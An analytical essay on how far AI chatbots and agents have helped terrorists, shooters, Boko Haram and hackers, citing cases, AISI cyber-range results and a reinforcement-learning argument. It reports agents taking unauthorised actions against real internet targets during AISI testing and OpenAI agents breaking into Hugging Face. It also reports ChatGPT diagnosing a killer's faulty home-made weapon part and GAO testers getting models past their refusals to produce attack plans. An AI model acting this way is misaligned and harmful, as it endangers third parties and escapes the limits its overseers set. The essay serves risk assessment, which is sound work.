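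On New Year's Day 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a master sergeant in the US Army's Special Forces, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, just before it exploded. According to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* (2025), he had asked ChatGPT about the quantities he needed and where to buy things. The local sheriff called this use of AI a "game changer". OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information that was already public and warnings against illegal activity.

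OpenAI's answer is plausible for questions like these, which a search engine handles well. The help also achieved little. Fortune (2025) reported that seven people had minor injuries and the hotel was almost undamaged. The sheriff thought Livelsberger had probably planned something worse, but the vehicle's steel sides absorbed much of the force. Livelsberger had years of military training and a chatbot's help, yet he did less harm than many attackers who had neither.

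In May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus died when his car bomb exploded outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, injuring four other people. NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025) reports that he used an AI program, which officials did not name, to look up explosives. The US Department of Justice (2025) said he did this three days before Daniel Park, who shared his extremist beliefs, visited him.

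OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (2025) traces Park's purchases of explosive ingredients back to October 2022, more than two years before Bartkus consulted the chatbot. The two men then spent about two weeks "running experiments" in Bartkus's garage, according to the criminal complaint quoted by the Long Beach Post (2025). Park later died in federal custody, so no court tested the allegations against him. If they are accurate, the project already had materials and a willing partner when Bartkus consulted the chatbot, and the men still practised before the attack. The chatbot may have saved them some reading, but it probably wasn't decisive.

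### Advice in conversation

Shootings need less technical knowledge than bombings, but some of the chat records are much fuller.

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there, who has pleaded not guilty. Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter’s harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026) examines a year of his prompts. In about the three hours before the attack, he asked eight questions about firearms and 11 about mass shootings, and asked when the student union was busiest.

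An OpenAI spokesman, quoted in The Western Journal's *Lawsuit* (2026), said ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available online. This seems true of most of the answers, although a search engine would not have commented on photographs of the gunman's own pistol and ammunition. His last question, roughly three minutes before the shooting, was about his shotgun. The shotgun then failed, so he used the pistol.

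The model may have had more effect on Ikner's motives than on his methods. He had sent it more than 6,600 messages over the previous 12 months, and in dozens of conversations he revealed loneliness, thoughts of suicide or an interest in extremist violence. ChatGPT suggested crisis lines and other support. A victim's widow alleges in a lawsuit that it also encouraged his delusions, which OpenAI denies. If she is right, a chatbot can strengthen intent as well as supply knowledge, but the defenders assume in their reply that the level of intent is fixed.

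A Finnish case raises the same possibility. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes a 16-year-old who spent months refining a manifesto and an attack plan with a chatbot before stabbing three classmates in May 2025. A stabbing takes no technical knowledge, so if the chatbot helped, it probably helped him organise his plans or made him feel less alone.

The clearest example of help that a search engine would not have given comes from the case of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, six of them at a school. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) recounts her conversations with ChatGPT about making and using firearms in the eight months before the killings. When she described the fault in a home-made part that kept failing, ChatGPT explained the likely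 cause, asked for details and offered to work out a better replacement.

A search engine could have found general advice about such parts, but it would not have diagnosed the problem with hers. Such diagnosis is the kind of interactive teaching that Stenersen thought was the main strength of jihadi forums. An experienced gunsmith could also have diagnosed the problem, but might have wondered why a troubled teenager wanted to know. OpenAI had closed one of her accounts in June 2025 over discussions of gun violence, but she used a second one.

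It is harder to say whether the advice changed the outcome. Many people have carried out school shootings with no such help, so the conversations alone don't show that fewer people would have died without it.

The deadliest bombing in these records was a car bomb that killed at least a dozen people near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025. The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) quotes a report by the monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism, which linked the plot to a cell whose "in-house engineer" had researched explosives using both ChatGPT and YouTube. Nobody has established how much each contributed. Beginners in the Active Site laboratory trial named YouTube as helpful more often than any single model, so the videos may have mattered at least as much as ChatGPT.

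### Why known cases are a biased sample

*“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), an analysis from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America that have involved generative AI since the start of 2025. Tech Against Terrorism lists 30 cases worldwide, with more than 70 deaths in total. Neither number measures how much the models helped. Gill and colleagues found that 76% of British terrorism offenders from 2012 onwards had learned something relevant online. As people move from search engines to chatbots, plotters will too, so the number of plots involving AI would rise even if chatbots taught them nothing extra.

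The known cases are also a biased sample, like those in earlier research on offenders, because police usually find out what someone asked a model only after an arrest or an attack. The cases rarely include people who got bad advice and gave up, or careful offenders who ran a downloaded model on a private computer. Police and reporters also have more reason to mention a chatbot than the search engine that the same person used for everything else.

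Researchers can avoid some of this bias by asking the questions themselves. Tech Against Terrorism sent almost 2,500 single prompts to 27 models and judged whether the replies went beyond what an ordinary search would provide. About a third of the replies contained something usable. Two openly available models whose safety training had been removed complied with 89% and 100% of the dangerous requests. Training to refuse is therefore much of what normally stops a model from answering.

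In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, published the results of a similar exercise. Its staff posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The Bulgarian news site Actualno (2026) reports that all four refused at first, but each produced a detailed attack plan in less than 12 hours.

Nobody carried out these plans, so we know only that they looked usable to specialists. A model that complies may still be wrong. The GAO's investigators were also patient professionals who could recognise a good answer, whereas a frightened or impulsive person might not.

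### Boko Haram's AI units

An armed group should benefit more from a model than a lone attacker, because its experienced members can try the model's advice, report what went wrong and ask again. Lone attackers have only a few attempts and often no one to consult.

Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* (2026), which summarises the interviews, both of the movement's main factions used commercial chatbots to identify captured equipment, fix weapons, improve explosives, plan attacks and review them afterwards. Foreign operatives linked to Islamic State trained selected commanders between 2023 and 2025, and about 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one of the sessions.

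The factions also set up specialist units to question the models and pass the answers to commanders. Most ordinary fighters could not use the tools. Juelich told the news agency AFP that the groups "have really institutionalised it" (eNCA, *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, 2026). This arrangement deals with one of the weaknesses Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found in weapons programmes, which often lost knowledge when people left.

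Former Boko Haram members credited AI with bigger explosions and with teaching them to send smaller, better-coordinated groups of fighters. Any competent officer could have taught them some of this, but Boko Haram may not have had one, and a chatbot was available whenever a commander had a question. Several months of access to a chatbot could have helped the group a good deal even if each answer is somewhere on the internet.

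Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's attacks, and she does not claim that any of them would have been impossible without it. Her interviewees were recalling a period when the group was also gaining battlefield experience and receiving foreign trainers, who could have taught other skills besides using chatbots. The interviewees were also enthusiastic about AI, and one former commander said that God had helped them "and so will AI". Their accounts are strong evidence that the group used AI widely, but weaker evidence of how much it helped.

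In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), Juelich describes the benefits as incremental and not yet enough for the catastrophic attacks that AI companies warn about. She argues that small improvements can add up to new abilities, and reports that former members said AI was important in learning to use drones as weapons. The group already had men who knew how to fight, which fits the argument that people with some skill gain more from a model than complete beginners do.

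### Faster attacks on computers

Hacking is a different test because much of the work is typing. According to Actualno, the FBI warned on 13 November 2026 that attackers in many countries were using an openly available AI program to automate several stages of an intrusion, from studying the target to stealing data. They could gain privileged access to a system in under three hours. The program is a tool for penetration testing, in which specialists attack a network with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

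The warning is good evidence that intruders work faster, but less clear evidence that they have gained new skill, because an experienced intruder can work faster without learning anything. A beginner who uses the same program to break into a network for the first time has gained a new ability, though perhaps only for as long as the program works. Speed alone can still do great damage, since intruders can use the time they save to attack more victims.

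The program also illustrates that hacking depends little on criminals' own writing. Defenders publish faults in software so that others can fix them, universities teach the methods, and security companies write detailed accounts of past attacks. All of them have good professional reasons to be accurate. Abreu and colleagues' condition for learning from many authors is that people write mostly about what they know, and this probably holds much better for hacking than for bomb-making or burglary.

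A hacker's work is also largely commands and code, which a language model can write directly. Running them takes no manual skill or trained eye. If a command fails, the computer returns an error within seconds, and the model can read it and try something else. A developer can automatically check whether the whole attack worked by testing whether the model has reached a protected file or gained control of a machine. Few other crimes have all of these features.

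### A simulated attack with 32 steps

AI models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), from Britain's technology ministry, DSIT.

Single tasks are a poor measure of whether a model can carry out a complete attack, so the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practice attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete them all, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* (2026). It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts,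 and a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 in May. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to finish, succeeded in 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* (2026). No model had yet completed a separate simulation of an industrial control system.

These ranges were easier to attack than a well-protected company. AISI pointed out that nobody was defending the network and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The designers had also planted a route through each range, so a model had to find a path that a person already knew.

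AISI then spent five months on a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. In December 2026 AISI announced that two had. The table includes Mathur's counts of completed runs, from *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (2026).

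| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-5.6 Sol failed even though The Decoder, a technology news site, had earlier reported that it had the best result of any model on The Last Ones. Its skill at following a planted route evidently did not enable it to find one of its own, which the next generation of models could do every time.

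Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that the Astra models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them", combined what they had learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Several features of the test limit what it can predict about real attacks. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no security staff watching it, and some standard protections were off for technical reasons. A set-up error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026), warned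 against reading the result as proof that AI can break into any well-protected organisation, but added that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human criminal, who would also have to get past the safeguards on commercial versions. A criminal could avoid those safeguards by using an openly available model. The Decoder reports that on AISI's individual cyber tasks, open models are four to five months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. The gap is wider on the simulated networks. AISI cautions that the narrower gap cannot be used to predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps.

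### Skill that no author demonstrated

Models gain abilities from reinforcement learning as well as from the training corpus, which the defenders' reply treats as the only source. A model attempts to break into a practice network, a program checks whether it succeeded, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. The model doesn't need an example of the whole attack, so it can learn even if the people who could have written one never did.

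If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose a model trained only on text succeeds once in 1,000 attempts (an invented figure). In 3,000 attempts, it would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt cost $168, as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run did, the total would be roughly $500,000, and a developer could run all the attempts at once. Rewarding the model's first successes raises its success rate, so the next round should produce more of them.

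Text still matters because it determines how skilled the model is when practice begins. A model that would succeed once in a billion attempts would almost never earn a reward to learn from. Developers can reduce this problem by starting with easier networks or rewarding partial progress. But this kind of practice works best on a model that already knows a lot about computers, and defenders' publications provide that knowledge.

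Models can also learn by trial and error during use. In Zero Energy, they ran experiments on systems they had not seen before and used the results to choose their next steps. Their training data could not have shown how those particular systems would respond. A model trained only to imitate text can do some of this, because its training data describes people running experiments, but training a model to succeed more strongly favours persisting until an experiment works.

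The range results don't show how much reinforcement learning, better training text and longer runs each contributed to the improvement. The Astra models may have combined published techniques in a new order, as a skilled human would. Even so, the results are hard to explain if a model can do only what some author in its corpus demonstrated. A lack of detailed text seriously limits a model that only imitates, but it is a much weaker limit on a current system that can practise.

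Two incidents may also weaken the claim about intent. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face without any criminal directing them. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026) describes a smaller incident at AISI the same month. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Mythos 5 took most of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest.

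AISI was right to urge caution in interpreting the incident, because the agents had been given a hacking task. They did not need a murderer's or a thief's motives to choose a real target. Cohen and colleagues predicted something like this when they argued that rewards can make a model do things that the people it learned to imitate never would. Few authors are malicious, but that offers little protection against an agent that causes harm while trying to complete an ordinary assignment.

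### How far practice helps with physical crafts

Physical practice is much slower and more expensive than practice on a computer. The common laboratory procedure in the Los Alamos study took three days, so doing it 3,000 times in a row on a single bench would take nearly 25 years. A laboratory could buy more benches or use robots, but it would still need materials for every attempt and a reliable way to measure each result. It would also have to replace spoiled cells and broken equipment, while a developer can reset a simulated network in moments.

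Practising violent skills can be fatal. According to Juelich, Boko Haram used AI to learn, among other things, how to jump motorcycles over defensive trenches. "Trial and error can kill you," a former commander told her, and he valued AI because it "gives you accuracy". A model may reduce the number of failed attempts, but a rider still has to practise the jump and may be badly hurt doing so.

Feedback is often poor as well. A burglar who fails may be in prison before he works out what went wrong, and one who succeeds may not know whether he was skilful or lucky. No developer could collect thousands of honest reports of such attempts for a model to learn from. Fraud is closer to hacking, because a fraudster works largely through messages and can see whether anyone replies. But people reply more slowly than computers and may call the police.

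Physical projects can also include parts that a model can practise on a computer. Juelich mentions that the Houthis, the armed movement in Yemen, used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code instead of a human engineer to write guidance software for a rocket. A model could become very good at writing such software without learning to build the rocket. But if the software was the hardest part for the group, this help would matter a great deal.

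Lack of knowledge has rarely been the only obstacle. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that armed groups that rely on local people for recruits and money also have reasons to avoid indiscriminate killing.

Skill gained on computers may still carry over to laboratory work. Forming a hypothesis, testing it and revising it is as useful when cells die as when a command fails. A model that has practised this on thousands of networks might become a better laboratory adviser, even if it has never handled a sample. The protocols that Mythos Preview wrote in April 2026 still contained about four critical failures each, so any carry-over was far from complete at the time. A person would also have to carry out every test the model proposed and report the result accurately.
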